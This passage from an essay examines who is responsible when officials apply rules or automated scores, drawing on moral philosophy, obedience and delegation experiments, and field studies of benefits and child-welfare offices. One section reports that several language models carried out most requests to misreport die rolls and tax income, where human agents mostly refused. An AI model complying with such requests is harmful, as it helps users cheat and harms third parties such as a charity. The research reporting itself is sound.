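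After readers took him to be attacking everyone who sticks to rules, Aaronson added a test based on how an official responds when told that a rule is absurd. An official who explains why the rule makes sense may be mistaken but isn't a blankface. Neither is one who says that it makes no sense but that they lack the authority to change it. A blankface ignores the argument and restates the rule, apparently pleased to have the chance.

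This test is about attitude, so Nadia could be a blankface although she could not have approved the claim, and Tess isn't one although she sent the letter. It is fairly good at identifying people who have lost their commitment to results, though a clerk who has explained the same rule forty times that day may look blank without enjoying anything. It is a worse guide to blame for the outcome. Admitting that the rule is senseless is easy, and an agency could even train its staff to do it, but the man leaves with no money either way.

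One of Aaronson's readers supplied the British word "jobsworth", from "it's more than my job's worth". Aaronson thought anyone who said this was already more honest than the average blankface. He had a point, because the jobsworth at least admits that breaking the rule would put their job at risk, so the claimant can judge whether that excuse is good enough.

### When many people contributed

If Nadia and Tess have good excuses, the man may reasonably ask who is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands", and Nissenbaum later counted it among her barriers to accountability. Two common answers are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to ask what each person caused and chose.

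His 2014 article shows why the usual answers disappoint. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or equally innocent. (Arendt said much the same of collective guilt in post-war Germany, where it protected the people who had actually done something.)

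Thompson instead proposes describing the failure more narrowly. We may not be able to name one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but we can name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. The same method works on the refusal. A dozen people were responsible for the sick man losing his benefit, but perhaps only two were responsible for the program having no field to record good reasons, and only the supervisor was responsible for sending the file back unread.

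He also thought senior officials could be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, because some faults are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. This is a good reply to Winograd's argument about rule-writers. Anyone who writes a rule about missed appointments for a disability scheme ought to foresee that some claimants will be too ill to attend, even though nobody could have foreseen this particular man's illness.

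Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that writers on the problem of many hands have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Winograd's "the result belongs to no one" describes a void, but the disability office looks much more like fragmented responsibility, with the drafter responsible for the missing exception, the developer or her client for the grey button, and the supervisor for the unread file.

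Thompson accepted that some of the harm can remain unaccounted for even after everyone has taken their proper share of blame. This can happen, for example, when the people who knew about a defect lacked the power to fix it and the people with that power did not know about it. For such cases, he proposed that organisations appoint particular people to oversee and correct their structure, so that somebody can be held responsible next time. He criticised the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to judge individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", but a reader could not tell from this whose job to redesign.

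### The case for following a rule that gives the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that the refusal was wrong and asked who has an excuse. A defender of rules would say that Olive does not need one. She has never used her override because she does not trust herself with it, and she may well be right not to.

When clerks are free to make exceptions, they can favour people who present themselves well. The man from intensive care has a letter from a consultant and explains himself clearly. Another claimant, just as ill, mumbles, has lost his paperwork and reminds the clerk of someone she dislikes. A rule that leaves no room for her sympathies protects him. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Do We Dislike Rules So Much* quotes the suspicion that most people favour discretion because they think they are unusually clever and well-liked, and so expect to benefit from favouritism. The post also argues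 that rules give better outcomes than individual judgement in many fields, including medicine.

A clerk's sincerity does not help much here, as some invented figures show. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 20 of 1,000 claims. Clerks may now override it, and they do so 60 times, always in good conscience. If 15 of those overrides correct an error and 45 create one, the office ends up with 50 wrong decisions instead of 20. In general, if clerks override *n* times and a share *q* of the overrides are right, the number of errors changes by

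n(1 − 2q)

so discretion reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The formula counts all errors equally, and wrongly refusing a sick man is surely worse than wrongly paying a healthy one. Overrides that approve claims can therefore be worthwhile at a lower rate of success.

The problem goes beyond error rates, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He described a rule as an entrenched generalisation. The missed-assessment rule, which exists to stop people wasting appointments, generalises from "missed without notice" to "wasting our time". It covers some people it should not, such as the man in hospital, and misses others, such as someone who politely cancels every appointment he gets. A person who decides each case on its merits would ignore the generalisation where it gives the wrong result, but someone following a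 rule treats it as a reason for the decision even there. If the clerk follows the rule only when she agrees with the result, she is making up her own mind and using the rule as advice. A rule used that way cannot restrain a prejudiced clerk, because she could also set it aside whenever the result looked wrong to her.

Schauer saw rules as a way to allocate power. When a legislature writes a rule for clerks to apply, it keeps control over decisions that it will never see. This connects with du Gay's defence of Weber's official, which holds that following impartial procedure is itself an ethical commitment. It is difficult to set aside one's own enthusiasms and dislikes to treat strangers alike, and on this view doing so is a moral achievement. For du Gay, Winograd's contrast between procedure and results is false, since the faithful clerk is committed to all the claimants she will never meet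 and to the public that chose the scheme. An official's conscience may also conflict with the procedure in cases where most of us would rather he followed it, as when a registrar disapproves of a couple's marriage.

The case is strong, and Aaronson accepts some of it. He would probably rather fly with a pilot who follows safety rules robotically than with one who ignores them at will. But several replies to it still count against Olive.

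On Schauer's account, rules create a presumption that gives way when the reasons against the result are strong enough. Refusing a man who was unconscious seems to be a plausible example, since nobody would defend it. It also leaves little room for prejudice, because even a clerk who disliked him would think the refusal was wrong. Schauer also recognised that an agency can have good reason to demand obedience in every case while a clerk who knows that a particular result is wrong has good reason to disobey. Her managers might then be right to discipline her for something she was right to do, which is uncomfortable but not contradictory.

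Rules can also make room for judgement. Law & Liberty's *When to Break the Rules*, on the historian Lorraine Daston's study of rules, describes a monastic rule that an abbot could apply correctly only by using discretion, because he had to understand the particulars of a case before deciding whether the rule applied. "Thinner" rules, which made decisions more uniform, spread later. The working paper *Bureaucracy vs. Democracy* argues that today's detailed regulation leaves responsible people little room to weigh competing interests, and that the planners who wrote it are often dead or retired and cannot adapt it. A rule on missed assessments could include an exception for good reasons, require written explanations and have a second official read them. Decisions would be somewhat less uniform, but clerks would not be free to play favourites.

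Olive's override is an exception of that kind. Her office decided that a person should be able to correct the program, and gave her that job. She never considers using the override, so she neglects part of the procedure and cannot defend herself with the argument for following procedure. That argument doesn't help Sam either, because reporting late letters favours no claimant over another, and a legislature that wants to keep control of its scheme would want to hear about them. Schauer and du Gay's defence applies to Tess.

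### The person nearest the failure

Insisting on personal responsibility risks placing it on whoever is easiest to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and argued that responsibility often falls on a human who had limited control over what the system did. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises the comparison, a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Naughton, in an Observer column, lists Elish's examples: the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

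Part of the problem is the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, a talk abstract from the University of Miami School of Law, contrasts that promise with practice, where control is spread across many people and it is harder to tell who is accountable. Suppose Nadia's managers respond to complaints by switching on her "approve" button and asking her to certify every decision. She now has power and authority on paper, but with 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, she has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. When a newspaper finds the man from intensive care, she is the person recorded as having certified the decision to refuse him.

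The four conditions protect Nadia only if people judge them by what she could actually do. She had no time to read the letter, so she did not know what it said. If she had slowed down to read it, she would have missed her target and perhaps lost her job. The managers who set the target could have known all this in advance. Her excuse is nearly as good as the complete and obvious one she had before the change, but now she has to prove it.

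Elish's argument is based on a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A careless operator can also claim to be a crumple zone as easily as a careless clerk can blame the computer. Olive would certainly make that claim, but it would fail because she had the letter, a working button and the time to press it. Thompson's overseers could end up closer to Nadia's position. An agency could appoint one, give him no staff and no power over the program, and dismiss him when the program next goes wrong.

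## Laboratory experiments on orders, delegation and automated advice

How far Nadia or Tess deserves to be excused depends on how much power she had, which is often hard to establish afterwards in a real office. In a laboratory, the researcher sets how much power each person has by deciding who gives the orders, who may refuse and what happens if they do, and can change one of these while keeping the others fixed. However, the decisions are small and artificial, and few of the people making them are officials.

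### Milgram's participants

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale to play the "teacher" in what they thought was a study of learning. As *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) describes the task, the teacher was told to punish wrong answers in a word-recall test with electric shocks that rose from 15 volts to a potentially lethal 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four set prods, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on". In Experiment 5, the most widely cited version, nearly two-thirds of the participants went up to 450 volts.

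Milgram attributed this to an "agentic state", in which people who accept an authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, describe people in this state as attending only to the authority's demands and insensitive to the victim's plight. On that description, they would be an extreme case of Winograd's clerk, obeying an experimenter instead of a manual.

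The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher explain the same experiments differently. They argue that participants carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed the science was worthwhile, which they call engaged followership. *Shock Treatment* (2015), which restaged Milgram's work from this point of view, draws a parallel with recent research on Nazi perpetrators. Historians have questioned whether Adolf Eichmann was the unthinking bureaucrat many readers found in Arendt's account. They describe functionaries who knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative in pursuing their victims.

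Milgram held that an order can stop a person caring about results. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the obedient participants did care about a result, the progress of science, and put it ahead of the man in the next room. "I was only following orders" would then misdescribe their state of mind, even if they believed it. A benefits clerk of this kind thinks that strict refusals protect the scheme from fraud, and she regrets the harm to the man from intensive care but accepts it. Urging her to care about results would achieve nothing, because she already does. She might change her mind if somebody showed her that refusing people in hospital catches no fraudsters.

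Some of the evidence for engaged followership comes from the experimenter's prods. Only the last is plainly an order, so it should work best on people who simply obey. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, every participant who heard it refused to continue. This result is less decisive than it looks, because those participants had already resisted three milder prods and were presumably the most reluctant in the study.

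In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested the theory by telling participants that an online analogue of Milgram's task would advance either neuroscience, which people see as typical science, or social science, which they see as less typical. In two studies, participants continued for longer when told the task would advance neuroscience. A third study did not find this difference.

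*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) raises several objections. In Haslam and Reicher's own research, social psychologists estimated how strongly Milgram's participants identified with each person in the room. They thought participants in Experiment 5 identified more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience in that experiment was among the highest Milgram recorded. In another team's research, participants who were told that the memory study was a purely commercial marketing test obeyed just as often as those who thought they were serving science. The paper also dismisses one of the opposing side's online studies because nobody in it inflicted harm, faced a moral dilemma or came under real pressure.

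The marketing result is hard for Haslam and Reicher to explain, because few people would be devoted enough to market research to hurt a stranger for it. The point about Experiment 5 is weaker, because the estimates came from experts decades later, and a comparison within one condition doesn't show whether obedience rises with identification across conditions. Milgram's agentic state is also difficult to confirm because nobody can observe it, although Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues note that most criticism of it rests on indirect or anecdotal evidence.

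*Conflict experience and resolution* offers a third possibility, that conflict is part of obedience. The participant thinks the demand is immoral, feels torn and resolves the conflict by complying. He resembles the frightened clerk who knows the refusal is wrong and sends it anyway. Counting how many people reached 450 volts would not distinguish him from a man in an agentic state or a man devoted to science. So a high rate of obedience cannot by itself support Winograd's claim about commitment.

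### Measuring the sense of agency under orders

People can flatter themselves when they answer questionnaires about responsibility, so in 2016 Emilie Caspar, Patrick Haggard and colleagues used a measure that gives participants no obvious way to do so. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. Earlier research had found that people perceive the delay as shorter when they move voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move, an effect psychologists call "intentional binding". A longer estimate is supposed to indicate a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own action.

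Besides sounding the tone, pressing the key took money from another participant or gave her a real and painful electric shock, and the person who pressed it earned money from the harm. Sometimes participants chose freely which key to press, and sometimes the experimenter told them which to press. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) reports that in one of these experiments participants estimated the delay between the keypress and the tone at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose and 426 when they obeyed. They also rated themselves less responsible under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

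The 2018 paper repeated the comparison with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could earn €0.05 for each shock. In one condition she chose for herself while the commander watched. In the other, the commander stood beside her, told her what to do and earned the same €0.05. Each condition had 60 trials. The effect appeared again in agents, whose estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Their ratings of their own responsibility fell from 89% to 41%.

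The commanders' estimates were almost identical whether they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) or merely watched (475), and a statistical test supported there being no difference. By this measure, nobody had much sense of agency over an ordered shock, since the agent had lost hers and the commander had not gained it. Yet commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, about as high as free agents did. They also ordered slightly more shocks than they had given when acting alone, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60.

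Caspar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Roland Pfister and others that also did not support the idea that a sense of agency passes up a chain of command. One person's key press led another person to act, and neither perceived the final outcome as closer in time. The leaders in that study had little to decide, because they had only one key and pressing it had no consequence beyond the chain. Much the same team has replicated the finding about agents, but attempts to extend the measure to people who act through others have found no effect.

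The commanders knew they were responsible and said so, which also makes it doubtful that the interval tracks responsibility in the sense that matters here. The interval may depend on choosing a movement and making it oneself, which is a small part of answering for a decision. Whoever drafted the missed-assessment rule made no movement when it was applied to the man in hospital, but she could still feel terrible about it. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) later used brain imaging to look for the systems behind these changes in agency and responsibility, which may eventually show how closely the two are connected.

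The ratings are easier to interpret but face a problem that the first of the five statements was meant to exclude. An agent under orders did have less choice, so a fall from 89% to 41% could be a sensible estimate of her changed position. At 41%, women who had a commander standing over them and a good excuse still took on a good deal of the responsibility.

### Who gets punished for a delegated decision

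Feeling less responsible helps an official little if everyone else still blames her. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people who lost out deduct money from those who had harmed them. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs (then about $2.40). A fair split gave everybody 5 points. An unfair split gave the first and second players 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. The first player could choose a split or delegate the choice to the second, who then had to make it. One randomly selected receiver could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

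In the main version, with 144 participants, the receivers mostly punished whoever made the final choice. In another version, with 132 participants, the first player could delegate the decision only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points deducted from the first player | Points deducted from the second player |
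| --- | --- | --- |
| First player chose it (could have delegated to a person) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it (could have used the die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| First player used the die and it picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

First players delegated more often when doing so could protect them from punishment. When receivers could punish, 56% of first players delegated to the second player, compared with 17% when receivers could not punish anyone. With punishment possible, delegating was the most profitable choice, earning first players 5.93 points on average against 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair. In a group that played ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

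To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher define a player's responsibility as his share of the increase in the probability of the bad outcome. Let α be the proportion of first players who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the proportion who delegate and β the proportion of second players who then choose the unfair split. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and the second player's unfair choice changes it to 1. If delegating raised the probability, the delegator's share of the responsibility is therefore

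(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

In the main version, α was about 0.17, δ about 0.56 and β 0.40. Delegating raised the probability from roughly 0.39 to 0.40, and the second player's choice raised it to 1, giving the delegator a share of about 2%. Receivers were harsher, assigning delegators about a quarter of the combined punishment. The comparison is rough because the formula should use what receivers believed about the other players, not what those players did. Still, receivers seem to have blamed the first player for not guaranteeing a fair split when he could have. Overall, the measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on the players' intentions.

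Passing the decision to another person cut the first player's punishment by about 69%, against 36% for passing it to a die. If the first player stands for a manager, the second for a clerk and the die for a machine, these figures suggest that a person protects the manager from blame better than a machine does. A manager who cares only about avoiding blame would therefore do well to leave a clerk with a working "approve" button, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. However, the second player in this game really had chosen to be unfair, so the receivers had reason to blame them. No version of the experiment included someone in Nadia's position after her managers switched on her button, when she had a choice on paper but no time to use it.

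The receivers also punished people only lightly for outcomes they had no choice in. When the first player was openly unfair, the receivers deducted only 0.75 points from the second player, who had gained just as much. This suggests that onlookers would put little blame on a clerk whose program really is locked, provided they know it is locked.

The die is an imperfect stand-in for a benefits program, though. It used no information about the receivers and applied no rule to them, and the first player chose to use it, whereas a clerk usually has to use whatever her office has bought. Nobody in the game said "the die decided", either. Receivers knew all the options and reacted to what had happened, so the experiment cannot show whether hearing a system defence changes anyone's mind.

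### Sharing a decision with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked the deciders themselves how responsible they felt. They recruited 399 people, mostly students, in Jena, Germany. Deciders chose between a fair option, which paid everyone €10, and a selfish one, which paid them €12 and the recipient €2. Some decided alone. Others shared the decision with another person or with a computer, and the selfish option went ahead only if both chose it. To keep the partners comparable, the computer picked the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. About 61 people actively decided in each condition.

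After choosing, but before they knew the outcome, they rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. People who decided alone gave ratings about 14 points higher than people who shared the decision with a person. Those who shared it with a computer gave ratings 2.35 points lower than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guilt barely differed between conditions. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people deciding alone, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

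This does not quite match the prediction that people would find it harder to share responsibility with a machine, since a machine cannot deserve blame. Having either a human or a machine partner lowered people's sense of responsibility, apparently by about the same amount.

They had some justification for feeling less responsible, because the selfish split happened only if both partners chose it. But either partner could prevent it by choosing the fair option, so someone who chose selfishly and hoped that the other would be fair had, in that respect, no better excuse than someone deciding alone. A clerk with a working override is in a similar position, because she can stop the program's refusal from taking effect.

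The paper's abstract changed between versions, which is a reason for caution. The abstract of the conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The abstract of the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports no treatment effect on perceived responsibility. The two abstracts may emphasise different comparisons, as the large difference was between deciding alone and having a partner. With about 61 deciders in each condition, the study could also have missed a modest effect. The confidence interval for the difference between computer and human partners runs from about 9 points lower to 4 points higher.

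Deciders' sense of responsibility for the other person's earnings did change with the kind of partner. In the computer condition, another person received the same payoff as the decider but had no say, and deciders felt 18.7 points more responsible for that person's earnings than for those of a human partner who also made a choice. Removing the other person's say apparently made deciders feel that they had to look after that person, though in this game that could mean making a selfish choice for the other person's benefit.

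Onlookers may care more about the difference between people and machines than the people making the decision do. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which participants had to delegate a decision that affected somebody else. About 73% chose a person and 27% an algorithm, although the algorithm exactly reproduced how people had behaved in an earlier game. Impartial observers rewarded participants more for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome. Together with the fairly severe punishment that receivers gave users of the die, this suggests that a machine is a rather poor excuse for whoever decided to use it. People may judge the clerk differently because she did not make that decision.

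### Giving a machine a goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who instruct a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned them an extra four cents. In the first study, which had 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves. Some wrote a rule telling a program what to report for each possible roll. Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example data, which contained honest reports, occasional cheating or a 6 every time. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were very similar to those in the first study.

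| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. A participant who cheats by writing a rule has to specify that a 2 should become a 6, while one who uses the dial can ask for profit and leave the program to work out how. Explicit rules kept people more honest than the newer methods did, presumably because the people writing them could see what the rules would do. If that explanation is right, it runs against one of Winograd's worries, that people who write explicit rules become detached from the results. People who wrote rules still cheated more than those who reported in person, which the researchers had not expected.

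Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. The main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The tendency to cheat more therefore looks real, but it would be wrong to conclude that 85% of participants knowingly lied.

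The researchers could not clearly interpret participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions. The study therefore shows that people behaved worse when the instructions were vague, but not that they felt less responsible for their behaviour.

In further studies, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for a person or for a language model. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions for the die task as asking for some cheating, and they asked for about as much cheating from people as from machines. In a version where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants wanted human agents to declare slightly more of the income (85.0%) than machines (82.9%).

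The agents' responses differed much more. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. All four models have since had successors, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

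In these experiments, the human agents most resemble clerks who are still committed to results. Many refused to do something wrong even when they were told to and offered pay for it. An office that replaces such people with software loses their refusals, whether or not the remaining staff feel less responsible.

Delegating to machines can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this effect in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Giving instructions in advance may help because it commits people to contributing before they are tempted to leave it to others. The same paper summarises an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber in which people who delegated to other people tended to choose the agent who would give away the least. What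 people delegate, and why, probably matters at least as much as whether the agent is a machine.

Two experiments with language models address blame more directly. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants could secretly hand their decisions to a model, and on average they did so about 41% of the time. People were about as generous to a partner who had chosen to delegate as to one whose decision the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour), so they did not punish the choice to delegate. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* tests whether people use ChatGPT to offload responsibility. Participants divided $10 with a stranger and could involve the chatbot only if they accepted a longer experiment. This let the researchers test whether participants valued the excuse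 without having to ask them.

### Advice that conflicts with the evidence

Benefits clerks more often receive advice from a machine than give it instructions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested how people in the Netherlands used such advice by showing them a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to computers as such.

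A second study, with 904 participants, repeated this result and varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

This is a different failure from automation bias. People who follow advice when it suits their prejudices are still exercising judgement, but badly, and the advice gives them something respectable to cite. This failure also weakens the argument that rules protect unpopular claimants from a clerk's dislikes. A rule that binds the clerk may protect them, but advice she can ignore might simply help her justify acting on those dislikes.

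The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third study did not show the selective pattern, nor did they defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but hard to check without a similar group from before the scandal. The officials also knew they were in a study and had no queue of cases waiting, so the study measured how civil servants treat advice when they have time to think about it.

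### Which of the five statements these experiments can test

Several of these designs bear on one of the five statements, but each leaves out a part of the comparison that the statement needs.

| Statement | Most relevant comparison | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt responsibility falls | Free agents and agents under orders; deciding alone or with a partner | Equal power, and people who differ in how they see their job |
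| Checking falls | Advice from an algorithm or an expert, against contrary evidence | A direct measure of how much people checked |
| Concern for the result falls | Human agents who refused to cheat at their own expense | A group working under the rule-application view |
| Software has a stronger effect than rules people apply themselves | Computer and human partners; algorithmic and expert advice | The same rule in a manual and in a program |
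| The defence reduces blame | Punishment after delegating to a person or a die | Anyone actually offering the defence |

Other researchers have addressed some of the gaps by presenting the defence to mock jurors or by changing what people must answer for. But the experiments described here all compare a machine with another person, either a partner, an expert or an agent. None compares a rule that a person invokes with the same rule computed by a machine. Where power was equal and people were deciding or taking advice, the machine and the person had similar effects. This is mild evidence against the idea that software has a special effect, but it doesn't show whether software differs from a manual.

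A direct test would be hard to design. Even if both groups of clerks had the same rule and the same freedom to depart from it, those with the manual would also have to decide whether "missed without notice" describes an unconscious man. If they felt more responsible than the clerks with the program, that interpretation might be the reason. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third group of clerks, who enter whether the claimant had a good reason for missing the assessment before a program computes the result. If these clerks felt and behaved like those with the manual, the effect would come from who interprets the rule. If they behaved like the clerks whose program requires no such judgement, it would come from receiving the answer from a machine.

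## Field studies of caseworkers, judges and police who use scores

Few people in the laboratory experiments had the queues, supervisors and returning claimants that benefits clerks deal with. Researchers who study working offices can't control who holds what power, as experimenters can, but they can see how people use a score over months or years, when a bad decision hurts somebody. Some have interviewed staff and watched them work, while others have used office records to count how often staff override the score. The two methods can give very different impressions of similar work, because people who constantly object to a system's output may rarely change it.

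### Discretion at the counter

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public in effect make policy, because the rules leave them room for judgement and they never have enough time to treat everyone as the rules intend. They cope by rationing their attention, favouring clients who are likely to succeed and settling for less than they once hoped to achieve.

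Another way of coping is to deny having any discretion. A welfare worker who could make an exception tells the client that the rules forbid it, which ends the argument and lets her avoid thinking that she might have helped. So officials used the system defence long before they had computers, and it was sometimes untrue. Lipsky's explanation also reverses Winograd's. Lipsky's worker starts out committed, finds that she has too many clients to live up to that commitment, and only then falls back on the rules.

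Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) described what happened when Dutch agencies automated student grants and traffic fines. In what they called a street-level office, an official meets the applicant and decides. In a screen-level office, the official still handles the case but types answers into a program that largely determines the outcome. In a system-level office, nobody handles individual cases, and the remaining staff build the system, run it or answer questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis argued that these changes move discretion to the designers and legal staff who turn a statute into code. An agency may therefore exercise a great deal of discretion even though everyone the public can speak to truthfully says they have none.

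The clerk with the greyed-out button works in the strictest kind of screen-level office, as did Australian staff whose software allowed no override. In a less strict office, she could still influence the result by how she entered the facts. In Poland, this influence probably mattered more than the override button.

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months working as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the United States. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he described three attitudes that such workers fall into when they cannot meet all the demands of their job. Each makes the work bearable by setting some of those demands aside. Indifferent workers process people and keep their distance. Enforcers concentrate on catching those who abuse the rules. Caregivers devote themselves to particular clients and have less left for everyone else.

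Only the indifferent worker resembles Winograd's clerk. An enforcer may quote the rules all day, but she does so because she cares about a result, much as Milgram's participants did if Haslam and Reicher are right. A researcher who recorded only what the two workers said at the desk could easily put them in the same category. Zacka observed only one agency, so his fieldwork cannot show how common each attitude is, but it suggests that pressure can affect people in several ways besides making them less committed.

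### Call workers in Allegheny County

The most closely studied score is probably the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016 for the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline. When somebody reports possible neglect or abuse, the call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

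The tool uses government records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care or to be the subject of another report, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Workers can still reject these reports if a supervisor agrees.

For some time after the launch, a fault fed wrong inputs into the calculation, often zeros in place of a history. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, since creating it on purpose would have been unethical. They calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers saw and did.

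| What the screen showed | Share of cases that workers screened in |
| --- | --- |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, in other cases | About 30% |
| "Mandatory screen-in", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in", when the label was a mistake | 57% |

The workers' decisions followed the correct score, which they could not see, more closely than the one on the screen. Had they simply accepted the output, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike. The results of investigators' visits suggest that the workers showed good judgement and were not just lucky. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

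The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but their selection changed. Among reports that qualified for the "mandatory" label under the recalculated scores, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers corrected scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. When the score was an overestimate, they clearly screened in fewer cases only in the highest band, and even there they sent 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a wrong label shows only that the program miscalculated. The pattern is also what one would expect if the workers were afraid of missing a child in danger, but the records don't show whether they were worried about the child or about the consequences for themselves.

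De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. This is a concern because a worker who has only seen cases with a score attached may not recognize a wrong score.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied racial disparities at the same office. They compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone if it had screened in every child it rated as high-risk. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The tool alone would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9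 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's disparity. In the same data, the gap was 7.8 points before the launch, when workers had no score. So workers may have declined to take on the tool's disparity rather than used the tool to remove one. The comparison also depends on an imagined policy of following the tool alone, which would have led to investigations of 58% of the children. That is probably more than the county could afford, and the tool's larger gap may come partly from that choice of cut-off.

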